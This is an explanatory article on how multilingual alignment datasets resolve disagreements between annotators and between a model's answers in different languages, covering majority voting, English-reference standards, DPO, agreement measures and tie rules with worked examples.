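# Majority Voting and Dominant-Language Standards in Multilingual AI Alignment

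## Where disagreement enters multilingual alignment data

A large language model acquires most of its abilities from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further so that its answers help people and do no harm, a process called alignment. This training uses alignment data, which consists of example answers and judgments about answers that show the model how developers want it to behave. A model that serves many countries needs such data in many languages, and the judgments do not always agree. Two people who compare the same two Hindi answers may choose differently, and one model may answer yes to a question in English and no to the same question in Japanese.

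Most training methods need a single target, so developers apply a resolution rule, a convention for turning conflicting judgments into that target. Two such rules are common in multilingual work. A majority vote adopts the option that more than half of the voters chose. A dominant-language standard uses the answer in the language for which the model has the most data, usually English, as the reference for all other languages.

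### From prompt to judgment

Alignment data starts with prompts, the questions and requests that a model is to answer. Developers can collect them from speakers of each language or translate them. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an NVIDIA dataset, used conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, in 13 languages besides English. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that multilingual part and Indonesian 2.1%.

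Whether developers translate prompts or collect them from users in each language determines which conflicts anyone can detect later. When a prompt is translated into every language, developers can compare the model's answers. A prompt from a Korean user may exist only in Korean, so no one can tell from the data whether the model would have answered a Spanish speaker differently.

Next, one or more models answer each prompt. Dang and colleagues used two. One worked mainly in English, and they machine-translated its answers. The other, trained for multilingual use, answered in each language directly. An automatic scorer ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases. This suited the team, who wanted the comparison to steer their model away from the stilted wording of translations.

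People or language models then compare the answers. In Wang and colleagues' project, three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could mark both answers invalid. Other developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that is instructed to give a short justification in Japanese and a rating from 1 to 10. The developers build their training comparisons from those ratings.

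A judge model only approximates human judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human choices in seven languages, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human verdicts. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%. That comparison understates the judges' performance a little, because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, and a constant guess does well on such data. On a measure that weights each type of verdict equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 and the constant guess scored 28.3. Newer models may do better.

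### How several judgments become one record

Training at this stage usually requires a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The raw judgments can be filtered and combined extensively before they become such a pair. Wang and colleagues removed every item for which at least one annotator found neither answer valid. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores closest together. They dropped the item if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.

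Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3. The team drops the last two scores, averages the other three to get −1.33, and records the first answer as slightly better. Now suppose only three annotators score the pair, giving 1, 1 and −1. Two of them favour the second answer, but the average of 0.33 rounds to zero, so the team records a tie and leaves the pair out of training. Under a majority vote, the second answer would have won.

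Developers do not always knowingly choose the rule that resolves disagreements between annotators. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) audited a six-language dataset in which two annotators had independently marked personal information in customer-service texts. Where the two disagreed and no third pass followed, the pipeline kept Annotator A's version in 98.7% of cases, and no released description of the dataset mentioned this default. It settled 4.2% of the Chinese prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. The labels were text spans, not preferences, and the audit covers a single company's pipeline, so the percentages may not carry over to other datasets. The same mechanism could easily occur in them, though, because any dataset with one label where two people disagreed must have used some rule to settle on it.

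### What training does with a preference pair

The older way to use preference pairs begins with a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

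The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning; a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

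Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model directly on the pairs. The first step is to work out how much an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ has gained since training began:

$$g(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $p_0$ the probability under a frozen copy from before training. For a pair with the chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser), the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

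$$L = -\log \sigma\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough to reach the same loss, so the model stays closer to the copy.

At the start of training, neither answer's probability has changed and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.5, the value Dang and colleagues used, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to about 0.41. Training averages the loss over all pairs, and the pairs the model still ranks the wrong way affect its updates most.

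The Bradley-Terry formula and the DPO loss each take one winner and one loser per comparison. If the data record only the winner, a three-to-two vote for A looks the same as a unanimous one. Under Bradley-Terry, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.41 points, but with a single record that A won, increasing A's lead always lowers the loss, however large the lead already is.

Ordinary preference training requires one winner per record, but a developer can enter each of the five judgments as a separate record, so that one response wins in three records and the other in two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Diverging Preferences* alongside majority aggregation, which they describe as the standard practice. Developers can therefore choose whether each question also has a single winner, and most have decided that it should.

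### Conflicts between people and conflicts between languages

Annotators often disagree even when they all work in the same language. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, which contains only English prompts. Over 75% of the disagreements they analysed involved matters such as answer length, complexity, or a vague prompt. Some annotators also misread the instructions or click the wrong button. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce, from legitimate variation in what people value. They object that most public preference datasets erase both.

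Adding languages to the collection adds annotator pools, which differ in how they judge answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators rated the two answers equal in overall quality in 2.0% of the Hindi comparisons and 33.5% of the Urdu ones. Wang and colleagues found that judgments in their multilingual subset clustered near zero, whereas those for general, scientific and coding prompts tended to favour one answer clearly. They suspected that this was because one company had supplied the multilingual annotators and another had supplied the rest, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who finds that speakers of two languages judge differently should probably check whether they were hired by different companies before attributing the difference to culture.

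The other kind of conflict arises without annotators, when a model answers the same question differently in different languages. How often this happens varies widely between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, against 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure rests on about 28 answers because Mistral refused so many of the questions.

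Models' answers to factual questions can also differ between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled free-form answers from four open models and found their factual answers unstable across languages. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models with a score that compares a model's ranking of candidate answers in English with its ranking in another language. The models scored between 35 and 42 out of 100 on factual prompts and between 65 and 67 on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

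Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. A vote across languages is one way to increase it. The word "vote" can mislead, because the votes are one model's answers in five or ten languages, with very uneven amounts of training text behind them. A "no" in Korean is the model's output and doesn't record the opinion of any Korean speaker.

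### A worked case: whether to tip

Qi and colleagues mention the question of whether to tip at a restaurant. The usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese because the customs differ. The question is culture-dependent, meaning that its appropriate answer varies by place or community, so answers may reasonably differ between languages.

A hypothetical model answers yes in English, Spanish and French and no in Japanese and Korean. A majority vote gives yes, by three to two, and so does an English standard. If the French answer changes to no, perhaps only because the developer sampled the model a second time, the vote gives no, by three to two, but the English standard still gives yes. The table lists the resulting preference pairs, each with its prompt and both answers in the language named.

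| French answer | Rule | Target | Preference pairs (chosen over rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Majority vote | Yes | Japanese: yes over no. Korean: yes over no |
| Yes | English standard | Yes | Japanese: yes over no. Korean: yes over no |
| No | Majority vote | No | English: no over yes. Spanish: no over yes |
| No | English standard | Yes | French: yes over no. Japanese: yes over no. Korean: yes over no |

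The construction follows published practice. Methods that vote across languages, such as *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), take their target from agreement among the languages. *CALM* translates the winning answer into the language of each differing answer and uses the translation as the chosen half of a pair. Methods that use English as the reference translate the English answer wherever another language's answer differs. The translation step matters for training. *CroCo* (2026) tested pairs whose two answers were in different languages, and results fell in six of seven languages when the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, by up to 4.7 points in French.

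While the French answer is yes, majority voting and the English standard produce identical data, so a developer could not tell from the pairs which rule was used. Both teach the model to tell Japanese and Korean users to tip. After the French answer changes to no, the vote trains English and Spanish towards no, although nothing about restaurants in any country has changed. The change in French does not affect the English standard, but if the English answer had been no, that standard would have trained all five languages towards no. The vote also depends on which languages are included. If Chinese is added to the original five with the answer no, the count is three to three and there is no majority.

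The model does not keep both its yes in English and its no in Japanese in any of the four rows, although most diners would want that outcome for this question. The DPO loss allows it, because the loss compares two answers to one prompt, $x$, and the English and Japanese questions are different prompts. A dataset can therefore reward yes after the English question and no after the Japanese one without contradiction. But when two annotators disagree about the same Japanese answers, their judgments conflict on one prompt, and a developer who wants one record has to pick, average or discard.

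When answers conflict between languages, the pressure to settle on one comes from the aim of consistency, which a project can adopt without stating it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes translated medical tests that keep the original answer key and count every departure from it as a model's mistake. One test uses the answers of Spanish physicians, and another applies an English key to Japanese. The translators may not have thought they were adopting a standard.

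## Deciding which disagreements should be settled

A resolution rule produces a label regardless of what caused the disagreement. Suppose an English text contains a threat, and the translator left the threat out of the Hindi version. Most English annotators call the text harmful and most Hindi annotators call it harmless, and both groups are right about what they read. A majority vote across the two groups would mark one group wrong. An English standard would label the Hindi text "harmful" even though it threatens nobody. Only a new translation solves the problem, so a developer needs to know the cause of a conflict before choosing a rule.

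### Five causes and how to check for them

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys research on annotator disagreement and groups the causes by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. The table below divides the causes more finely, so that each has its own check and remedy. The order of the checks matters, because a mistranslation or a vague instruction can look exactly like a difference in values until someone rules it out.

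| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Give the same rater the same item again later | The rater's answer changes | Correct or discard the judgment |
| Translation fault | Translate the text back into the original language; ask bilingual speakers to judge both versions | The meaning shifts, or one person judges the two versions differently | Repair the translation and collect new judgments |
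| Unclear instruction | Ask raters what they took the criterion to mean; try a tighter definition | Raters describe different criteria, or the gap between languages narrows | Rewrite the instruction and collect new judgments |
| Difference in local fact | Look up the law, guideline or custom in each place | Each answer is correct in its own place | Keep both answers and state the place in the prompt |
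| Difference in judgment | Compare agreement within and between languages over many items | Agreement stays lower between languages after the other checks | Choose a resolution rule or keep both judgments |

Annotators make mistakes often enough to justify the cost of checking for them. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, whose annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing each annotator 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds 500 judgments and $250.

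They also estimate that it takes 15 to 20 repeated items to measure one annotator's reliability. If 5% of items are repeated, that annotator has to rate 300 to 400 items in total. Annotators in a small language pool may never rate that many, so a developer should probably repeat a larger share of their items.

Back-translation lets developers check a text in a language they can't read, but it misses some faults. If a translator renders an English idiom word for word, the back-translation may return the original idiom even though Hindi readers can't understand the Hindi version. Bilingual speakers can catch this. If the same bilingual person calls the English version harmful and the Hindi version harmless, the conflict doesn't come from a difference between two groups of people. The instructions need the same check, because developers usually translate those too, and the Hindi word chosen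 for "harmful" may have a narrower meaning than the English one.

Repeat ratings can't reveal an unclear instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. All three could give the same ratings a month later because each still uses their own definition. For high-stakes projects, they suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. A developer can also give half the annotators in each language a more precise definition. If the ratings then differ less between languages in that half only, the original wording caused at least part of the gap.

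### When both answers are correct

Differences in local fact are easiest to see in medicine. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* divides earlier research into two positions. Researchers who favour consistency hold that correct medical answers rest on science and should match across languages. Those who favour adaptation hold that answers should fit the local health system and culture.

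The case for consistency is partly about safety. XLingHealth, like some other translated tests, keeps its original English answers as the standard for what counts as correct. Its developers justified this by warning that wrong or incomplete health information can lead to deaths. Most teams that translate such tests say they do so because other languages lack medical data, and few defend the assumption that the English answer is correct everywhere.

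That assumption fails for some questions. Osteoporosis guidelines in the US and the German-speaking countries are both meant to identify patients at high risk of fractures. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty. A model that recommends a different calculator in German than in English may be correct in both languages.

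The problem with ignoring this became clear when Dey and colleagues used HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria reflect Western practice, to score a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks for Indian dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the US, and for breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law.

Other medical facts hold everywhere. A drug works by the same mechanism in Delhi and Denver, but the recommended age for a screening test may differ. The paper reports finding no benchmark that separates these two kinds of question, so developers have to do it themselves. It helps to ask which document would settle the question. If a pharmacology textbook would, the answer should be the same in every language, whereas an answer that comes from a national guideline depends on the country.

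The language of a question is a poor guide to the country it comes from, though. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and a single Spanish answer could be wrong for two of them. Stating the country in the prompt lets a developer keep several correct answers without contradiction, although some researchers count it as bias if a model's answer changes at all when a patient's identity is stated.

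Expert opinion doesn't settle the choice between consistency and adaptation. The paper reports a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred consistency, against 53% in Spain and 43% in the US. Only the German result differed clearly from an even split. Language technology researchers were divided too, but at least 75% of the anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. The survey asked for one general position, so it can't show whether a doctor who chose consistency would also want it for screening guidelines. It covered only wealthy Western countries. No one has tested which approach leads patients to make better decisions.

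### Measuring agreement

Some conflicts will remain after these checks, and these may be real differences in judgment. Developers can look for them by comparing how often annotators agree within one language with how often they agree across two languages. The simplest measure is raw pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label.

Raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. If nearly every text in a dataset is harmless, annotators who label at random in those proportions will usually agree. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. Take $N$ items with $n$ ratings each, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of annotators who put item $i$ in category $j$. The raw pairwise agreement on item $i$ is

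$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

The average of $P_i$ over all items is $\bar{P}$. If $p_j$ is the share of all ratings that fall in category $j$, the agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares, and kappa is

$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) describes the case with two categories, where the chance term is the sum of two squares.

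Suppose annotators in two languages both reach a raw agreement of 0.80. In one language, half of all ratings are "harmful", so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. In the other, 15% are "harmful", which raises chance agreement to 0.745 and lowers kappa to about 0.22. The second group may have a lower kappa because it received milder texts, but a developer who compared only the kappas might conclude that its annotators were careless.

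*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that no threshold for a good kappa is universally accepted. It also cites Stefanovitch and Piskorski, who found that traditional measures often fail in multilingual settings. It is safer to report kappa with raw agreement and the share of each label.

### Twenty annotators and one text

Ten English annotators and ten Hindi annotators judge the same text, each group in its own language. Nine English annotators and two Hindi annotators call it harmful.

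Kappa is not useful for a single text, because its chance term is then calculated from the same ten ratings as the agreement itself. It equals −1/9 for both groups here, as it would for any split that wasn't unanimous. Raw pairwise agreement distinguishes the two groups. The nine English annotators who said "harmful" form 36 agreeing pairs out of the group's 45. In the Hindi group, the eight who said "harmless" form 28 agreeing pairs, and the two who said "harmful" form one. Across the groups, 18 pairs agree on "harmful" (9 × 2) and 8 agree on "harmless" (1 × 8).

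| Comparison | Pairs | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within English | 45 | 36 | 0.80 |
| Within Hindi | 45 | 29 | 0.64 |
| Between English and Hindi | 100 | 26 | 0.26 |

The pooled vote is 11 to 9 for "harmful", and one changed vote in the English group would produce a tie. Someone who saw only that count would take the text for a borderline case, although neither group is evenly divided.

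Independent mistakes are very unlikely to explain the gap. If the text were plainly harmful and each Hindi annotator had a 10% chance of mislabeling it, at least eight of the ten would do so less than once in a million times. Luck in who joined which group is also an unlikely explanation. Randomly splitting the 20 votes into two groups of ten would produce a gap this large about once in 180 tries. Something shared within at least one of the groups probably caused the gap.

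One text can't show why the Hindi annotators' labels differed. The cause could be a bad translation, a Hindi instruction that defined harm narrowly, a training session at the company that hired the Hindi annotators, or a real difference in norms. How the text was chosen also matters, because a developer who searched 300 equally divided texts for the widest gap should expect to find one or two like this by chance.

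More texts would help separate these explanations. If the Hindi annotators are more lenient about everything, they may have understood the scale differently. If the gap appears only for texts on certain topics, such as religion, a difference in norms or local knowledge becomes more likely. But two of the Hindi annotators sided with the English majority, and Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's judgment from their group. They cite a study in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

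### The same memes in five countries

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) collected judgments on enough items to make such a comparison. They took 300 memes with English captions and produced versions in German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They removed captions that relied on wordplay, machine-translated the rest, and had two native speakers of each language, both fluent in English, correct the translations. At least five native speakers from one country (the US, Germany, Mexico, India or China) judged whether each version was hate speech, and the majority decided that country's label.

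Pairs of countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes on average. The US and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the US and India least, on 67%. To measure how much disagreement would arise regardless of country, the team repeatedly formed random groups of five from the annotators of all countries. Two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Three of the ten country pairs, including the US and Germany, agreed about as often as the random groups, and the other seven agreed significantly less often.

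Annotators also disagreed within each country. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle missing ratings, ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the US. The country labels therefore look more certain than the votes justify, and a second panel of five Mexicans might well have labelled some memes differently.

Overall strictness explains only part of the disagreement between Indian and American annotators. Indian annotators labelled 60% of the memes as hate speech, and Americans labelled 51%. If the Indian annotators had simply been stricter, the two groups would have disagreed on about 9% of the memes, but they disagreed on 33%. These figures imply that only the Indian annotators saw hate speech in roughly 21% of the memes and only the Americans did in roughly 12%, so a single adjustment for strictness could not reconcile their labels.

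The team then asked seven people fluent in Hindi and English, each born in one of the two countries and living in the other, to explain the conflicting labels. An author and a hired annotator sorted the explanations. They put 84.6% under cultural themes such as social norms and sensitivity towards minorities, 10.3% under ambiguity and 5.2% under language errors. The cultural share is probably too high. Random groups disagreed on 21% of the memes, so many of the conflicts between US and Indian labels could have arisen between any two small panels. People who know both cultures also tend to give a cultural reason when asked why the two differ.

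One meme joked about New Year in Cologne, and only the German annotators called it hate speech. The city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints over the events of 31 December 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute over refugee policy. Annotators elsewhere may have disagreed with the German annotators about what counts as hateful, or they may never have heard of that night. A developer could find out which by explaining the reference and asking them to label the meme again.

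Having a language model sort the conflicts would be cheaper, but the available evidence is discouraging. Given the English memes, GPT-4o matched the US labels 75.8% of the time and the Indian labels 63.1%. Prompting it in the other culture's main language brought no meaningful improvement. In the medical paper, 11 open models answered the survey in the role of a medical professional and chose consistency 83.6% of the time, against 53.7% for the real professionals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

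### How much of the disagreement is noise

Multi3Hate gives a developer reason to preserve differences between countries, but some of the judgments behind such differences may be unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators sometimes have no preference to report and answer only because the task requires it. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri's team examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. Because the team looked only at cases with large differences, these results can't show how common such noise is.

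The *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the rate. In it, 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 English prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points.

Noise at that rate would lower agreement in any study, including Multi3Hate. It can't easily explain why the US and India agreed less than random groups did, because random groups contain the same noisy annotators. But it could account for many of the conflicts on individual memes, where a developer has to decide what to keep.

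Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they compared the variance of each person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, with the variance of randomly chosen scores by the same person. They split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five from each half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, 17 labels flipped when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may include labels that flipped when the consistent raters were removed.

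The measure is open to question because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. A person who scores a question about privacy law at 5 and a request for help with stalking at 95 has good reasons for the wide spread in their scores on the privacy theme. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily no matter which raters a developer removes.

Removing raters also changes the standard that a model learns. The more consistent half of raters scored the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so a model trained only on their labels would probably refuse more requests. Li and colleagues, who collected the ratings, regard disagreement as a sign of differing values, and found that scores varied with education and experience of online abuse. But those and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation, so much of the rest could be noise.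 Whether filtering raters produces a better reward model remains untested.

Keeping every judgment would also be a mistake. A developer who kept all three scores for the reply to "Hello" would train the model on differences of opinion that nobody holds. It is safer to discard judgments that annotators contradict when they rate the same item again than to discard annotators whose scores are widely spread. In a multilingual project, the developer should also count how many judgments this filter removes in each language. Annotators who received a badly translated instruction will probably contradict themselves more often, so filtering before the instruction is fixed would remove mostly their votes.

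## Majority votes among human annotators

Careful people will still disagree about some items even after a developer discards the judgments of annotators who contradict their own answers on those items. Developers usually settle these disagreements by vote. The vote isn't neutral, because its result depends on earlier choices about whom to hire, how many people judge each item, what to do with ties, and whether to drop items that split the annotators.

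### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury would reach the right verdict. His jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct one, and voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

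$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term gives the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to form a majority. As the number of voters grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below it.

Nine annotators who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 73% of the time, and 101 produce one about 98% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, nine produce a correct majority 38% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them, and 101 produce one about 16% of the time. So before adding annotators in a language, a developer needs to know whether they are right more than half the time. Annotators who read a badly translated instruction could easily be right less than half the time on the items that the bad wording affects.

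Independence is hard to achieve too. Annotators who read the same faulty translation tend to make the same mistake. If one item in five has a fault that misleads most readers, a majority vote will get only about 80% of the items right, however large the panel. Pay can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because disagreeing could cost them money. When several workers guess at the same client's wishes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had judged independently.

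The theorem does not support majority voting when neither option is correct. Suppose most American annotators find a joke harmless, most Indian annotators find it hateful, and neither group has misread anything. Then there is no correct option, so $p$ and $P_n$ are undefined. A larger panel would still give a more precise estimate of the share of the pool that finds the joke hateful, but that share depends on how many Americans and Indians the developer hired.

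### One pool, three languages

Suppose a developer's annotators are 70% English speakers, 20% Hindi speakers and 10% Swahili speakers. Each annotator compares the same two answers, A and B, in their own language, and the developer counts the votes together.

| Language | Share of annotators | Share who prefer A | Contribution to A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 65% | 45.5 points |
| Hindi | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
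| Swahili | 10% | 10% | 1.0 point |

A wins with 54.5%. If each language had equal weight, the same votes would give A 38.3% and B would win. Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer, because it gives each Swahili speaker seven times the influence of an English speaker. But a pool that is 70% English because English speakers were easiest to hire is also weighted, by convenience rather than by a deliberate choice.

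Training on the pooled votes hides the disagreement between languages. A Bradley-Terry model, which turns win rates into score differences, puts A ahead by 0.18 points. Fitted to each language separately, it would put A ahead by 0.62 points in English and behind by 0.41 in Hindi and 2.20 in Swahili. The pooled score would also be 0.18 if 54.5% of the speakers of each language preferred A, so it doesn't show that nine in ten Swahili speakers preferred B.

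This happens when a developer stores one label for the pair and applies it to every language version, or has all annotators judge the English text. If the developer instead keeps each group's votes with the prompt in that group's language, the reward model can in principle learn three different gaps.

In practice, only a few people from the pool judge each item. If 10% of the pool speaks Swahili, the probability that Swahili speakers form the majority of a random panel of three is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%. With five people, it falls to 0.9%. Larger panels help when annotators make independent mistakes about a question with a correct answer, but they also make the smallest group less likely to hold a majority.

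Small panels have a different weakness, which is that they often disagree with each other. A random panel of three from this pool would choose A 57% of the time and B 43% of the time, so two such panels would agree only about 51% of the time, barely above the 50% rate for two coin tosses.

### The rules behind two multilingual datasets

In the NVIDIA dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues average the three closest scores for each comparison instead of taking a majority vote. This can remove minority views more thoroughly than a vote would. If five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the team keeps the first three, whose average rounds to 2, and records the second answer as clearly better, just as if all five had agreed. If only three people had judged the pair, with scores of 2, 1 and −2, the team would have dropped the item because the range was too wide. A dissenting score can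 therefore get an item dropped or have no effect on its recorded score, depending on how many other people judged the item.

Wang and colleagues drop widely split items because they take a wide split as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. That is reasonable for coding questions, but for questions about religion or family, the filter could remove exactly the items on which communities differ. Filtering also raises the reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.89 for the rest. The team names it as one reason for these high figures, so the figures don't show how much the annotators agreed before filtering.

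The team also asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words. This presumably kept out fluent speakers of Korean or Vietnamese who can't write English, and whose preferences may differ from those of speakers who can. Some of the language pools were also small. The smallest, Indonesian, has only about 170 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset.

Volunteers built the other dataset. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 people wrote and ranked conversations in 35 languages. Several people ranked the replies to each message, and the project merged their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It works in three steps:

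1. For each pair of replies, count how many rankers put one above the other.
2. Sort these results from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted.

Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three put A above C and B above C, so the method accepts those results first. It then accepts A above B, which two of the three support, and the merged ranking is A, B, C. Skipping matters when preferences form a circle. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The method has to skip one of these results, and because all three are equally strong, the winner depends on the order in which the software processes them.

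The project changed its settings over time, but the published ones call for three rankings and allow two replies per message. With only two replies, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, so ranked pairs gives the same result as a majority vote.

No rule for merging rankings could have corrected for who took part. English and Spanish dominate the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community, and note that a small number of very active users did a large share of the work. Since each conversation is in one language, merging the rankings mostly settles disagreements among people who share that language, but it still combines the votes of Spanish speakers from different places, such as Madrid and Lima.

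Because both teams published their rules, an outsider can work through cases like these. Checking how a rule treated particular groups of annotators also requires the individual votes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which two kinds of annotators had judged the same items. Two of the four datasets Jha examined were unusable. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, contains only combined scores with no annotator identities, and in PRISM only one person judged each conversation.

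### Ties

One of the usable datasets was MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, which left no majority between them, so a tie rule determined the expert label for about half of the dataset.

Jha tried several rules for settling split votes and checked how often the resulting expert and crowd labels conflicted. Under the rule "A, then B, then tie", when two annotators disagree, the item gets whichever of their labels comes first in that order.

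| Rule for split votes | Expert and crowd labels differ | They name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| No rule: only items on which neither group split | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

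The first four rows use the same annotator judgments. Suppose both crowdworkers choose B, while one expert chooses A and the other chooses B. Under the rule in the top row, the expert label is A and the crowd label is B. If the developer instead treats the experts' split as a tie, the two labels still differ but are no longer opposites. Cases like this are common in MultiPref because B labels outnumber A labels by 1.78 to 1.

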